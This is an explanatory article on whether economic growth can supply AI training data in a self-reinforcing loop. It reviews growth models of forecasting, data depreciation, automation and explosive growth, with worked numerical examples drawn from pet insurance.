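# Economic growth as a source of training data for AI

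## What the data loop is

The data loop is a proposed feedback between artificial intelligence and economic growth. More capable AI raises economic output, and the added activity produces more data, such as sales records, repair logs and call recordings. Engineers train the next AI systems on that data, which makes those systems more capable. Parts of the idea are decades old, but it has become more important since AI systems began to learn nearly everything they can do from examples, because a shortage of the right examples could limit what they can do.

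Whether the loop matters depends on how much AI capability raises economic output, how much new data that output generates, how much the new data adds to the stock in use, and how much the larger stock improves capability. If any of these four links is weak, the whole loop is weaker.

### Round the loop

A pet insurer might use an AI system to settle claims. The system reads a vet's invoice, compares it with the policy and proposes a payment, and a human adjuster corrects any wrong proposals.

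Capability here means how well the system does this job. It raises output when adjusters process more claims in a day and the insurer can sell cheaper policies to more people. The size of the increase also depends on factors outside the system. If the law requires an adjuster to read and sign every payment, a system that makes half as many errors may save very little time.

Output then produces data as a by-product. Each claim adds an invoice, a proposed payment and sometimes a correction. *Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp and Chung, 2024) treats this as one of the main differences between data and technology. Developing a new technology takes skilled staff, perhaps a laboratory, and often many failures, whereas most business data is a by-product of transactions. The by-products that could train an AI for office work include call transcripts, a law firm's past cases and a hedge fund's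 investment process, which are all examples from *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026). Technology firms have also begun to build imitation workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where an AI can practise. This data is made deliberately, so the supply grows only if somebody pays for more.

A firm's capture rate is the amount of usable training data it obtains per unit of activity, and it can fall as the AI improves. Suppose the claims system errs on 10% of 100,000 claims, and adjusters make 10,000 corrections. If a better system errs on 5% and the insurer's business grows to 120,000 claims, the number of corrections falls to 6,000. Correctly settled claims are still informative, but usually less so than mistakes.

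The data generated in a year is a flow, and all the data that is still useful, from any year, is the stock. Different kinds of data lose their usefulness at very different speeds. *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) contrasts data on the demand for fashion, which goes stale as tastes change, with mailing addresses, which mostly stay valid. The insurer holds both kinds. The price of a hip operation five years ago is a poor guide to today's price, while examples of how vets lay out their invoices stay useful.

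Because the stock of data is large relative to one year's flow, it responds slowly when the flow changes. If an insurer has 100 units of useful data and each year loses 20 to ageing and gains 20, its stock stays at 100. If its business then grows by 10% and stays at that size, the inflow rises to 22 a year and the stock rises gradually towards 110, reaching 102 after one year and just under 107 after five.

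In the last link of the loop, somebody has to retrain the system on the stock of data. Retraining has diminishing returns, so each further unit of data adds less than the one before. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) write in *A Model of the Data Economy* that most of the predictive value comes from the first few observations. For large AI models, researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.

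Many firms use AI without retraining it on the data their work produces. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the European Union's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still trying it out. According to the law firm DLA Piper, only 21% said they retrain models on internal data, and 27% use bought-in models unmodified. At insurers in the second group, an adjuster's correction fixes the claim at hand but does not improve the model.

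The New York insurer Lemonade describes a complete loop in its own business. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), the company wrote that "faster growth expands our data advantage", which in turn sharpens its pricing models. Lemonade argues that pet insurance helps because pet owners claim often, so data accumulates quickly. The news site CTech reported that the company's average cost of processing a pet claim fell by 68%, from $44 to $14. This drop is consistent with a data loop, but equally consistent with Lemonade buying better AI from outside or spreading its software costs over more claims. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

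### Elasticity and the product rule

Economists measure the strength of a link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes, with everything else unchanged. If 1% more capability raises output by 0.5%, the elasticity of output to capability is 0.5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it formally as ∂log Y / ∂log X, the slope of Y against X on logarithmic axes. If Y = X^a, the elasticity is a.

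The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because each link multiplies the percentage change from the link before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the elasticity of output to capability is 0.5, that of capability to data is 0.2, and data grows in proportion to output. A 10% gain in capability then raises output by about 5%. Once the stock of data has caught up, it is also about 5% larger, which raises capability by about another 1%. The strength of the loop is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the next round adds about 0.1% to capability.

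The loop weakens if the capture rate falls as output grows, as with the corrections above, or if by-product data is a small part of what the system learns from. If such data makes up a tenth of the training material, 5% more of it enlarges the whole by only 0.5%. A low capture rate does not by itself weaken the loop. For example, an insurer that keeps one record in a hundred still gets 5% more records when claims rise by 5%.

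The other consequence is that AI capability's lack of a natural unit matters less for the data loop than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues see flaws in two common measures, an index from the research group Epoch AI and the length of the tasks an AI can complete. But if a researcher replaces a capability score with its square, the elasticity of capability to data doubles and the elasticity of output to capability halves, so their product stays the same. Researchers need to know that product, which is how much output responds to data through AI.

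### Acceleration and amplification

The phrase "growth that feeds on itself" covers two claims that people often confuse. One is that the loop can keep making growth faster even if nothing outside it increases. The other is that the loop amplifies growth that has some other cause, such as better chips or a larger workforce. A loop can amplify growth in this way even if it is far too weak to keep growth accelerating on its own.

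Acceleration can sustain itself only if the strength of the loop exceeds 1. If we ignore ageing, the yearly inflow of data is proportional to D^s, where D is the stock of data and s is the strength of the loop. The stock's growth rate is then proportional to D^(s−1). With s = 0.1, each doubling of the stock raises the inflow by only 7%, so the growth rate falls by 46%. With s = 1, the inflow doubles along with the stock and the growth rate holds steady. With s above 1, the inflow more than doubles and growth speeds up. If s stayed above 1 by a constant margin, output would become unbounded within a finite time, which is what economists mean by explosive growth. But s may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change along the way, so an acceleration may be temporary.

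Amplification has no such threshold. The textbook case is physical capital, which Jones (2010) works through in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*. Higher productivity raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and the machines raise output again. If α is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, the rounds add up to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α). With a capital share of about a third, the total is about 1.5, so the economy grows about one and a half times as much as it would from the initial productivity gain alone, and then the process stops.

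The same sum for a data loop of strength 0.1 gives 1/(1−0.1), or about 1.11. If data keeps pace with output, steady growth of 2% a year from other causes would become about 2.2%, or 4% at a strength of 0.5. Even the smaller gain would add up over decades, but it would not be a take-off.

Loops also reinforce one another. When Jones adds the goods that firms buy from each other, such as electricity and raw materials, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3. By the same reasoning, adding a data loop of 0.1 to the capital loop would raise the multiplier from 1.5 to about 1.76. This is an 18% increase, compared with 11% from the data loop alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes if technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. A data loop too weak to cause explosive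 growth alone might therefore help cause it in combination with other loops.

### One firm and the whole economy

The same arithmetic works for a company as well as for a country. Cunningham and colleagues use output to mean either GDP or the revenue of one AI firm. They think the firm's version of the loop is clearly under way, because a growing firm can afford more chips and data without driving up their prices much.

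However, a company's loop can run without the economy-wide one. Lemonade grew from 2.4 million customers to nearly 3 million during 2025, according to Insurance Journal. When a dog owner switches to Lemonade from another insurer, the dog falls ill as often as before, but Lemonade now gets the treatment records instead of the rival. Lemonade's own data may therefore grow quickly without any increase in the country's stock of veterinary claims. The economy-wide loop runs only if there is more activity or if somebody records more of it.

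However, data is non-rival. Any number of firms can use the same records at once, so one insurance claim could in principle improve every insurer's system. Veldkamp and Chung see this as a force for increasing returns that favours large economies. They also describe why the benefit may not arrive. In a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, firms hoard their data because they fear that competitors will use it to displace them.

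### Where the idea comes from

The data loop's earliest precursor in growth theory is learning by doing. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow (1962) began from the observation that more capital per worker could not by itself explain rising incomes. Economists of the time attributed the rest to technical progress, which they assumed came with the passage of time. Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and looked for the source of progress in production experience. In *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos recalls that Arrow had been struck by a 1936 finding by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright. The labour needed for the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of the number built cut the hours per airframe by about a fifth.

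Workers take this kind of experience with them when they change jobs, but data stays with the firm, which can copy and sell it. This difference, which Veldkamp and Chung describe, is one reason economists came to model data separately. A first step was research on business cycles from 2005 onwards, some of it by Veldkamp. In those models, economic activity reveals information about the state of the economy, firms use that information to invest more wisely, and the extra production reveals more. The researchers did not yet call this information data.

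*A Model of the Data Economy*, by Farboodi and Veldkamp, grew out of a 2019 draft, became a working paper in 2021 and was revised again in 2026. Firms in the model use data to forecast, for instance, whether blue or green cars will sell. In *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi and colleagues, data instead trains AI systems that take over tasks from workers. These systems can run in many copies, and the automated work generates further data. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026 mainly about AI that speeds up AI research, describe the loop in one sentence, saying that growth caused by AI "also generates more data", which raises AI capabilities and with them growth.

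These economists disagree about how much growth the data loop can produce. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that data used for forecasting cannot sustain growth on its own, because no forecast can be better than perfect. Farboodi and colleagues conclude that data used to train AI makes growth explosive once the stock of machines grows along with it. Cunningham and colleagues leave the data loop out of their main calculation, which focuses on software and computing power, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower.

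## The view that data alone cannot sustain growth

*How Will the Data Economy Grow?* (Columbia Business School, 2020), an article about an early draft of Veldkamp's work with Farboodi, reports her view that data resembles capital, because firms use it to make forecasts and "perfect forecasts have a finite value". Data is also non-rival, as are ideas, which economists usually credit with sustaining growth. But capital has diminishing returns and wears out, so an economy that only accumulates machines eventually stops growing, and on Veldkamp's view the same limit applies to data.

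### Guessing a moving target

Suppose a pet insurer has to set a premium for elderly labradors. If the premium is too low, the insurer loses money on every dog, and if it is too high, owners go elsewhere. The best premium also keeps moving, because vets change their prices and treatments. In the model by Farboodi and Veldkamp, every firm faces a problem of this shape. Each period it chooses a technique, which is a single number that can stand for a price, a delivery route or a staffing level. The best technique is the sum of a target, θ, and a random disturbance. The target moves according to

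θ(next) = average + ρ × (θ(now) − average) + shock.

Here ρ is the share of today's departure from the average that carries over to the next period, and σ² is the variance of the shocks. The disturbance is luck that is new each period, such as an outbreak of kennel cough, and no amount of data helps a firm predict it.

The quality of a firm's product falls with the squared distance between the technique it chose and the best one. In the simplest version, quality is A = Ā − error², where error is that distance and Ā is the quality the firm would reach if it chose the best technique. The firm's output is A × k^α, where k is its capital and α is less than 1, so capital has diminishing returns.

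A firm generates data as a by-product of making goods. If it makes k^α units, it obtains n = z × k^α data points, where z is its capture rate. Each data point is a noisy signal of where the target will be next period. The amount of data depends on how many units the firm makes, not on their quality, so better forecasts bring in more data only if they lead the firm to produce more.

Farboodi and Veldkamp define a firm's "stock of knowledge" as the precision of its forecast of θ. This precision, Ω, is 1 divided by the forecast's expected squared error, so an insurer with an expected squared error of 0.2 has a precision of 5. Precision is a convenient measure because each new independent data point raises it by the same amount. But because the expected squared error is 1/Ω, each data point reduces the error by less than the one before. Doubling precision from 1 to 2 reduces the expected squared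 error by 0.5, while doubling it from 10 to 20 reduces it by only 0.05.

### How fast knowledge ages

Accountants usually write off an asset at a fixed rate. Farboodi and Veldkamp instead derive the ageing of data from the movement of the target. If a firm's squared error today is 1/Ω, and it uses the same information to forecast the next period, the squared error becomes ρ²/Ω + σ². Part of the old error carries over and the new shock adds its own variance. Converting this back into precision and adding the new data gives the law of motion

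Ω(next) = 1/(ρ²/Ω + σ²) + n × (precision of one data point).

The first term is the old knowledge that is still useful, and the second is what the firm has just learned. Firms that buy or sell data have a further term for the trade. The share of old knowledge lost in each period is

depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω).

If ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a firm with a precision of 1 sees its squared error grow from 1 to 1.1, so it loses 9% of its knowledge. A firm with a precision of 5 sees its squared error grow from 0.2 to 0.3, so it loses 33%. The same shock removes a larger share of the second firm's knowledge because it is larger relative to that firm's initial error. With these values, the knowledge that carries over can never exceed a precision of 10, however much the firm knew.

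Data ages faster when σ² is larger, so data on a stock exchange's order flow ages quickly, while data on customers' addresses ages slowly.

The table continues the example, with Ā set to 1 and luck always reducing quality by 0.1. It shows where a firm settles if it gains the same amount of new precision each period.

| New precision per period | Precision at which the firm settles | Share lost each period | Quality |
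|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 27% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 36% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 46% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 0.90 |

Successive doublings of the data flow raise quality by 14%, 9% and 6%. The gains shrink because faster ageing means that doubling the data less than doubles precision, and because extra precision has less and less error left to remove. The elasticity of quality to data drops from about 0.19 over the first doubling to 0.08 over the third and keeps falling towards zero, so a data loop that works through forecasting weakens as it runs.

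### Why one firm can speed up while the economy levels off

A young firm's growth can instead speed up for a while. When the firm knows little, a few more data points cut its errors sharply. Its product improves, each unit earns more, the firm expands, and the larger business generates more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a lone newcomer, in an economy where every other firm has reached a steady state, can follow an S-shaped path on which its knowledge grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth slows again when extra knowledge hardly improves the product, so the inflow of data levels off while the losses from ageing keep rising. The proof requires conditions including strong demand, low costs of adjusting to new data and an α below one half. With other values, the newcomer's growth slows from the start.

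A firm that starts without data can get stuck, because it makes a poor product, sells little of it and so collects little data. If its first products are bad enough, it has to lose money before it can make any, and the early losses are in effect a payment for data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. Amazon was also paying for warehouses and software, so its losses are consistent with the theory but are only weak evidence for it.

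When all firms learn together, their learning affects prices. Good products are scarce and expensive at first, which encourages every firm to produce a lot and collect data early. As quality improves everywhere, prices fall and firms gain less from expanding. The economy's knowledge and output therefore grow fastest at the beginning and then level off.

A rough calculation with Farboodi and Veldkamp's parameter values suggests that falling prices can remove most of the gain in data from higher quality. They set α at 0.4 and assume that prices fall by 0.93% when quality-adjusted output rises by 1%. Suppose, for simplicity, that firms ignore the value of data when deciding how much to produce. If only one firm improves its quality by 10%, its price stays the same, and its production and data each rise by about 7%. If every firm improves by 10%, prices fall so far that production and data rise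 by only 0.3%.

The second figure depends heavily on the price response. If that response were a tenth as strong, data would rise by nearly 6%. Farboodi and Veldkamp also tried this weaker response and found that it made no visible difference to their own estimates. A steep fall in prices is also more plausible for one industry than for a whole economy, where incomes rise with output and people can buy more of everything. Still, one company's rapid growth on its own data is weak evidence of how strong the loop is when its competitors are learning too.

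### Two conditions for lasting growth

Farboodi and Veldkamp then ask whether output could keep growing in some other version of the model, still without new technology. They count growth as sustained if, from some date onwards, output rises by at least a fixed percentage in every period. Their Proposition 4 gives two conditions, and growth stops if either fails.

The first condition is that output must become infinite as forecasts approach perfection. If perfect forecasts are worth only a finite amount, output has a ceiling, and growth at a fixed percentage would eventually reach it. Farboodi and Veldkamp think infinite output is implausible because a society that knew tomorrow's conditions could, at best, produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow. An insurer that knew the right premium for every labrador would waste nothing on bad guesses, but it could still insure only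 as many labradors as exist.

The second condition is that nothing relevant to production is truly random. Even if perfect foresight made output infinite, firms would still have to reduce their prediction error to exactly zero, which is possible only if today's observable data fully determines tomorrow. Any remaining randomness keeps the error above zero and output finite. The disturbance in the basic version of the model is random in this way, so that version fails the second condition as well as the first.

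The second condition is hard to dispute. The first depends on what the ceiling Ā represents, as the finance professor Erik Loualiche argued in 2020 when he discussed an early draft by Farboodi and Veldkamp at a conference. If Ā is what firms could achieve with today's technology, he said, data mostly helps them estimate demand. If it is a theoretical limit, like the speed of light, the ceiling is much less restrictive but hard to connect to real measurements. He asked why Ā should be bounded at all, given that firms can use data to create new products. Farboodi and Veldkamp hold technology fixed to isolate what data does without it, so their result covers better use of existing methods but does not explain where new methods come from.

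### How close the ceiling might be

If the ceiling on growth from forecasting is far away, that growth could still matter for a long time. Farboodi and Veldkamp fit their model to the United States between 2003 and 2018. They measure firms' knowledge by comparing listed companies' published sales forecasts with their actual sales, and these forecasts became more accurate over the period. They take the persistence (ρ = 0.98) and size (σ² = 0.0026) of the shocks from a series on US productivity. They infer the value of better forecasts partly from survey evidence on how much firms cut investment when they become less certain about the economy.

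In the fitted model, GDP without any data would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018. With unlimited data, it would have been almost 30% higher in 2003 but only 12% higher in 2018. If that is right, more than half of the possible gain from more data disappeared in fifteen years. The remaining 12% equals less than six years of growth at 2% a year.

The same figures imply that data contributed a lot to growth while the gap was closing. If the cost of having no data rose from 12% to 22% of GDP, data added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, in an economy that grew by roughly 2% a year. That seems high for better forecasting alone, and one likely reason is that the method counts every improvement in accuracy as an increase in data. Farboodi and Veldkamp accept that better forecasting technology may explain some of the improvement, but point out that this does not distort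 their measure of data's value. It matters for the data loop, however, because better software can improve forecasts without the economy generating more data.

Farboodi and Veldkamp mainly estimate how much output the official statistics miss. People get free apps in exchange for their data instead of money. Ordinary purchases also involve a little of this barter, since a shop that values its customers' data can charge slightly less. Statisticians record only the money. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that US GDP should have been 3 to 6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018, with the gap reaching 6% in 2018. If the gap widened steadily from 3% to 6%, correcting it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. That increase would come from counting output that already existed, so it isn't evidence that data makes an economy grow faster.

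The estimated value of a year's new data for use within a single period quadrupled between 2003 and 2018, while its value over its whole useful life only doubled, largely because knowledge depreciates faster when firms have more of it. Using the constant 6.6% annual depreciation rate that accounting rules imply roughly halves the estimated value of data.

### When data raises productivity directly

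A ceiling on forecasts is not the only reason to doubt that data can sustain growth. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, which appeared in its final form in 2020, have no such ceiling. They leave forecasting out and treat data as an ingredient of production. Their main illustration is the self-driving car, where each mile driven produces data that improves later trips. A firm's output is

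Y = D^η × L,

where L is labour, D is the data the firm can use and η is the elasticity of output to data. If η is 0.1, ten times as much data raises output by 26%, and another tenfold increase raises it by 26% again, without limit.

Each unit sold generates one unit of data, so output and data form a feedback loop of strength η, which multiplies gains from other sources by 1/(1−η). Jones and Tonetti put η between 0.03 and 0.10, so a 1% gain from another source becomes a gain of between 1.03% and 1.11%. Output would explode only if η reached 1, which is ten times the top of their range.

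Long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from population growth. More people buy more products and generate more data, and every firm can benefit from the larger total. Data's contribution to growth in income per person is η/(1−η) times the rate of population growth, so data adds between 0.03 and 0.11 percentage points if the population grows by 1% a year, and nothing if it stops growing. Jones and Tonetti assume, for convenience, that data becomes useless after one period. This probably has little effect on long-run growth, because in a steadily growing economy a stock of data that depreciates at a constant rate grows as fast as the flow of new data.

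Farboodi and Veldkamp object that models like this one leave out the step in which data improves a prediction, and so miss the tension between returns that rise at first and fall later. Jones and Tonetti describe their formula as a convenient choice and suspect that their main result, the benefit of letting many firms use the same data, would hold even if returns to data were bounded. The disagreement matters less for lasting growth than it might seem, because an elasticity well below 1 is enough to make the loop fade whether or not returns are bounded.

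### When data feeds research

Farboodi and Veldkamp allow one exception to their result. If firms use data for research, its benefits can accumulate. In this version, quality starts each period from the level it reached before, and accurate forecasts determine how much the firm adds to it:

A(now) = A(before) + gain, where the gain is larger when the forecast error is smaller and is never negative.

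A drug company might use patient records to choose which compound to test next. Once it finds a better drug, it keeps that drug even after the records go out of date. A perfect forecast still has only a finite value in each period, but in this case that value adds to earlier gains.

Even so, the formula does not give steady percentage growth. If each period adds 0.1 to quality, growth is 10% when quality is 1 and only 1% when quality is 10. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that exponential growth needs gains that multiply quality, so that each discovery raises it by a certain percentage, however high it already is. Better data could permanently raise the growth rate by making that percentage larger, but the rate would stop rising once firms were choosing their research projects perfectly.

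Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, also put data into research and reach a less hopeful result. In their model firms combine researchers with data bought from consumers to invent new products:

new products = constant × N^ζ × data^ξ × researchers^(1−ξ),

where N is the number of products that already exist. Past inventions help with new ones, but ζ is less than 1, so the stock of products becomes harder and harder to expand by a given percentage. Long-run growth is again proportional to population growth and falls to zero when the population stops growing. This is the main difference from the exception above, which works only if discoveries do not become harder in this sense.

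The supply of data also works against growth in this model. Consumers dislike giving up their privacy, and as they become richer, payment for their data means less to them. Each person therefore provides less data over time. In examples from Cong and colleagues with moderate privacy concerns (ζ = 0.85, ξ = 0.5 and population growth of 2%), income per person grows by about 3% a year while data per person shrinks by about 3%. Halving population growth halves both rates. If firms own the data and need not pay for it, the supply can grow, but under standard values it still grows more slowly than the economy.

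Cong and colleagues do find a feedback loop between growth and data on the way to this long-run state. People in a poor economy consume little, so they generate little data, and the shortage holds back research. As the economy grows, the shortage eases and growth can speed up for a time. An economy that starts out growing slowly may take longer to escape the shortage. Allowing firms to reuse old data doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

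### Data that trains a reusable model

Farboodi and colleagues argue that using data to set a premium in a changing market differs fundamentally from using it to train a system to read invoices. In their account, training data does not depreciate, and it produces AI models that firms can copy at scale. Farboodi co-wrote both economic models, so they are better read as describing two uses of data than as rival accounts of one.

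The older research also leaves out much of what modern AI learns from. Veldkamp and Chung focus on records of transactions, such as clicks and purchases, and set aside music, poetry and technological breakthroughs, although a computer can store those too. Language models, however, learn from nearly every kind of writing.

The objection is convincing about ageing, and the depreciation formula already allows for knowledge that does not age. If ρ is 1 and the target never moves, σ² is 0 and the depreciation rate is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The rules of arithmetic never change, and the layout of a vet's invoice hardly changes, so knowledge of such things can keep accumulating without any losses to replace.

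Even if data never went out of date, it could improve predictions only up to a limit. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that training data also serves to improve predictions, since a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. An insurance claims system that already settles every claim correctly cannot become more accurate. Copying it to every insurer may bring a large benefit, but each insurer then reaches the same limit.

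However, the ceiling on accuracy limits output less once AI replaces workers as well as improving their decisions. An insurer's claims system that has stopped improving can still take over work from adjusters, and the insurer can run more copies of it by buying more computers. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave automation out of their model and suggest that others could add it. With automation, how far output can grow depends on how many tasks AI systems can do and how quickly the economy builds the machines to run them.

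## The view that data and capital together make growth explosive

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues model an economy that uses data to automate work rather than to make forecasts. In this model, data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output unbounded within a finite time.

### How past output makes capital more productive

The economy in their model makes one final good out of many tasks, such as reading invoices, drafting contracts and driving vans. People can do every task and are equally good at all of them. Capital, meaning computers and robots together with the AI that runs on them, can also do every task, but its productivity depends on data:

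output per unit of capital = f × D^η,

where D is the data available for that task. The exponent η is the elasticity of productivity to data. It lies between 0 and 1, so data has diminishing returns. Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in their numerical examples, as an illustration and not as an estimate. At that value, twice as much data makes capital 15% more productive, and it takes 32 times as much data to double productivity.

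They chose this form partly because people learn a job from far fewer examples than an AI system needs, while AI keeps improving with more data than any person could absorb. The factor f varies between tasks. It might be low for a long job with many steps whose outcome is clear only at the end, and high for work that leaves detailed records such as video.

The stock of data on a task is an initial amount plus the economy's total output of that task since then. Each claim an insurer settles, for example, adds one unit to the data on settling claims, whether a person or a machine settled it. Data never goes out of date.

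Producers then use whichever is cheaper, capital or labour, so a task can stay with people long after an AI system is able to do it. Suppose an adjuster earns $30 an hour and settles 10 claims an hour, at a cost of $3 each. An AI system that rents for $60 an hour and settles 15 claims an hour costs $4 per claim, so the adjuster keeps the work. If more data raises the system's speed to 25 claims an hour, its cost falls to $2.40 per claim and the producer automates the task. With η at 0.2, that improvement takes about 13 times as much data.

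### Full and partial automation

Tasks with plenty of data become cheap, so producers use more of them and generate more data on them. Whether the other tasks keep up depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. σ is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two tasks when their relative cost changes by 1%. If producers need tasks in nearly fixed proportions, σ is close to zero.

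Suppose the economy has twice as much data on invoices as on contracts, and machines do both tasks with the same f. The ratio of invoice output to contract output is 2^(ση). With σ at 0.5 and η at 0.2, the economy produces only 7% more invoice work than contract work, so the new data is spread much more evenly than the old, and the data on contracts catches up. With σ at 5.5 and the same η, the economy produces 2.1 times as much invoice work as contract work, and the gap in data widens.

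The threshold between the two cases is σ = 1/η, which is 5 when η is 0.2. If σ is at or below this value, the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero in the long run. If σ is above it and tasks also differ enough in f, automation stops before it reaches every task. Capital then concentrates in a few tasks with abundant data, and some automated work can return to people.

Evidence on capital and labour suggests that real economies are below the threshold. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of advanced AI, reports that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, that elasticity should be at least as large as σ, because when capital gets cheaper, producers automate more tasks and also make more use of the tasks already automated. So σ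 is probably no higher than 1, and the model would lead to full automation unless something outside the model prevents it.

Data spillovers remove the threshold. Data from invoices might help an AI system read medical records, and data from medical records might help it draft letters to vets. Farboodi and colleagues model this by letting each task use a weighted sum of the data from all tasks. If data from every task can reach every other task through a limited number of such steps, and no connection is vanishingly weak, the economy becomes fully automated whatever the values of σ and η. This happens because every task's usable data eventually keeps pace with the economy's total.

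It is uncertain whether real tasks are connected in this way. Farboodi and colleagues cite experiments in which training a language model on one task helped with similar tasks but had mixed effects on dissimilar ones. Data from office work may do little to help automate surgery. In their simulations, spillovers can also raise the level of automation considerably, but they do not make automation fast in the long run.

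Strong spillovers within one group of tasks can delay automation elsewhere. If software tasks improve each other quickly, they may attract capital that other industries would have used. According to the formula for when those industries begin to automate, this happens only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, more productive software tasks need less capital, which leaves more for the rest of the economy.

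### Slow automation with a fixed stock of capital

Full automation can take an extremely long time if the economy doesn't build more machines. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that this case of a fixed capital stock might approximate a period when supply chains prevent firms from quickly adding computing power.

Late in the process, the share of tasks left to people is roughly proportional to D^(−η), where D is the data on the next task to become automated. As that share shrinks, people concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, so the flow of data on the remaining tasks rises in proportion to D^η. If the stock of data grows by an amount proportional to D^η each year, it eventually grows with time as t^(1/(1−η)). This gives

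share of tasks done by people ∝ t^(−η/(1−η)).

At η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so each halving of the share of tasks people do takes 16 times as long as the one before. If people did 20% of tasks after ten years on this path, they would do 10% after 160 years and 5% after 2,560 years. The factor is very sensitive to η. It is 2 if η is 0.5, and 512 if η is 0.1.

This law describes the late stage, but the early stage can look quite different. In one simulation that starts with a huge stock of data, automation rises steeply until it covers about 95% of tasks, then slows. The model's time units don't correspond to years, so the simulation shows the shape of the path but not how many years it would take.

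This rough estimate of the speed is not from the paper. Suppose people already do only a small share of tasks and the data on the remaining tasks is growing by 3% a year. If η is 0.2, the share people do at first shrinks by about 0.6% a year, and it takes 625 years to halve.

Output growth slows in the same way. Output is proportional to t^(η/(1−η)), so at η = 0.2 each doubling also takes 16 times as long as the one before. Growth fades because, with a fixed stock of capital, the strength of the data loop is η, which is below 1.

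### Why growing capital changes the result

Farboodi and colleagues then let households invest part of output in capital, which wears out over time. To keep this version tractable, they give every task the same f and the same initial data, and leave out spillovers. In Proposition 7, they state that there is a path, consistent with households' saving choices, on which output and consumption become unbounded within a finite time. By then the economy is fully automated.

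In the proof, data keeps accumulating even if capital is shrinking, because people can always produce something. Data does not depreciate, so the growing stock eventually raises capital's productivity above any given level. From some date on, investment therefore exceeds capital's depreciation, and capital grows permanently.

Ignoring labour can only understate output, and it leaves production as D^η × K, where D is the stock of data and K is the stock of capital. All of this output becomes data and a fraction of it becomes capital, so K eventually stays above some fixed multiple, ω, of D. Data then grows by at least ω × D^(1+η) a year. Since this exponent is above 1, the stock of data becomes unbounded in finite time.

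Most of the loop strength comes from full automation. When machines can do everything, doubling the number of machines doubles output, so the capital loop has a strength of 1 and can sustain steady growth without the data loop. Adding the data loop brings the total to 1 + η, which is above 1 for any positive η. If capital's share of income stayed below 1, η would have to be larger than the gap between that share and 1 to bring the total above 1.

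Other models of explosive growth also depend on rising productivity, but they usually don't explain why it rises. Farboodi and colleagues compare their result with the economist William Nordhaus's. He assumed that capital's productivity grows exponentially by itself and that capital substitutes easily for labour. In their model, data raises productivity, and capital and labour may be poor substitutes at the start.

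Households must also keep saving as they become richer. As the explosion nears, their saving rate approaches 1/((1+η)θ), where θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With η at 0.2 and θ at 2, the rate approaches 42% of output.

Wages, by contrast, stop rising. More productive machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but automation also crowds people into fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel out. People also generate the data that later lets machines replace them. Growth in this model could therefore be explosive without making workers richer, unless they also owned capital.

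### A rough time to the explosion

Farboodi and colleagues give no estimate in years, but a simplified version of their model, which is not in the paper, provides one. Suppose that machines already do every task, households invest a constant fraction s of output, and neither data nor capital wears out. Suppose also that the capital stock starts at s times the data stock. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital, so the two stocks stay in this proportion and grow at the same rate:

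growth rate = g × (D/D₀)^η,

where g is the initial growth rate and D₀ the initial stock of data. The growth rate rises as data accumulates, and solving the equation for the date when D becomes infinite gives

time to the explosion = 1/(η × g).

With η at 0.2 and initial growth of 3% a year, this is 1/0.006, or 167 years. The table shows the economy's path, and its last column shows what would happen if the economy kept investing but capital's productivity stayed at its initial level.

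| Year | Growth of data and capital | Growth of output | Output, as a multiple of year 0 | Output if productivity never rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 7.5% | 9.0% | 244 | 20 |
| 150 | 30% | 36% | 1,000,000 | 90 |

The acceleration is modest for the first fifty years, and an economist might attribute it to something else. Most of the increase comes in the last few decades before the explosion.

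The time is inversely proportional to both η and g. Halving η to 0.1 doubles it to 333 years, while raising initial growth from 3% to 10% shortens it to 50 years. The 3% figure fits poorly with the calculation's assumption of full automation, because it resembles growth in economies where people still do most of the work. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating production could raise long-run growth more than tenfold, even after allowing for scarce natural resources.

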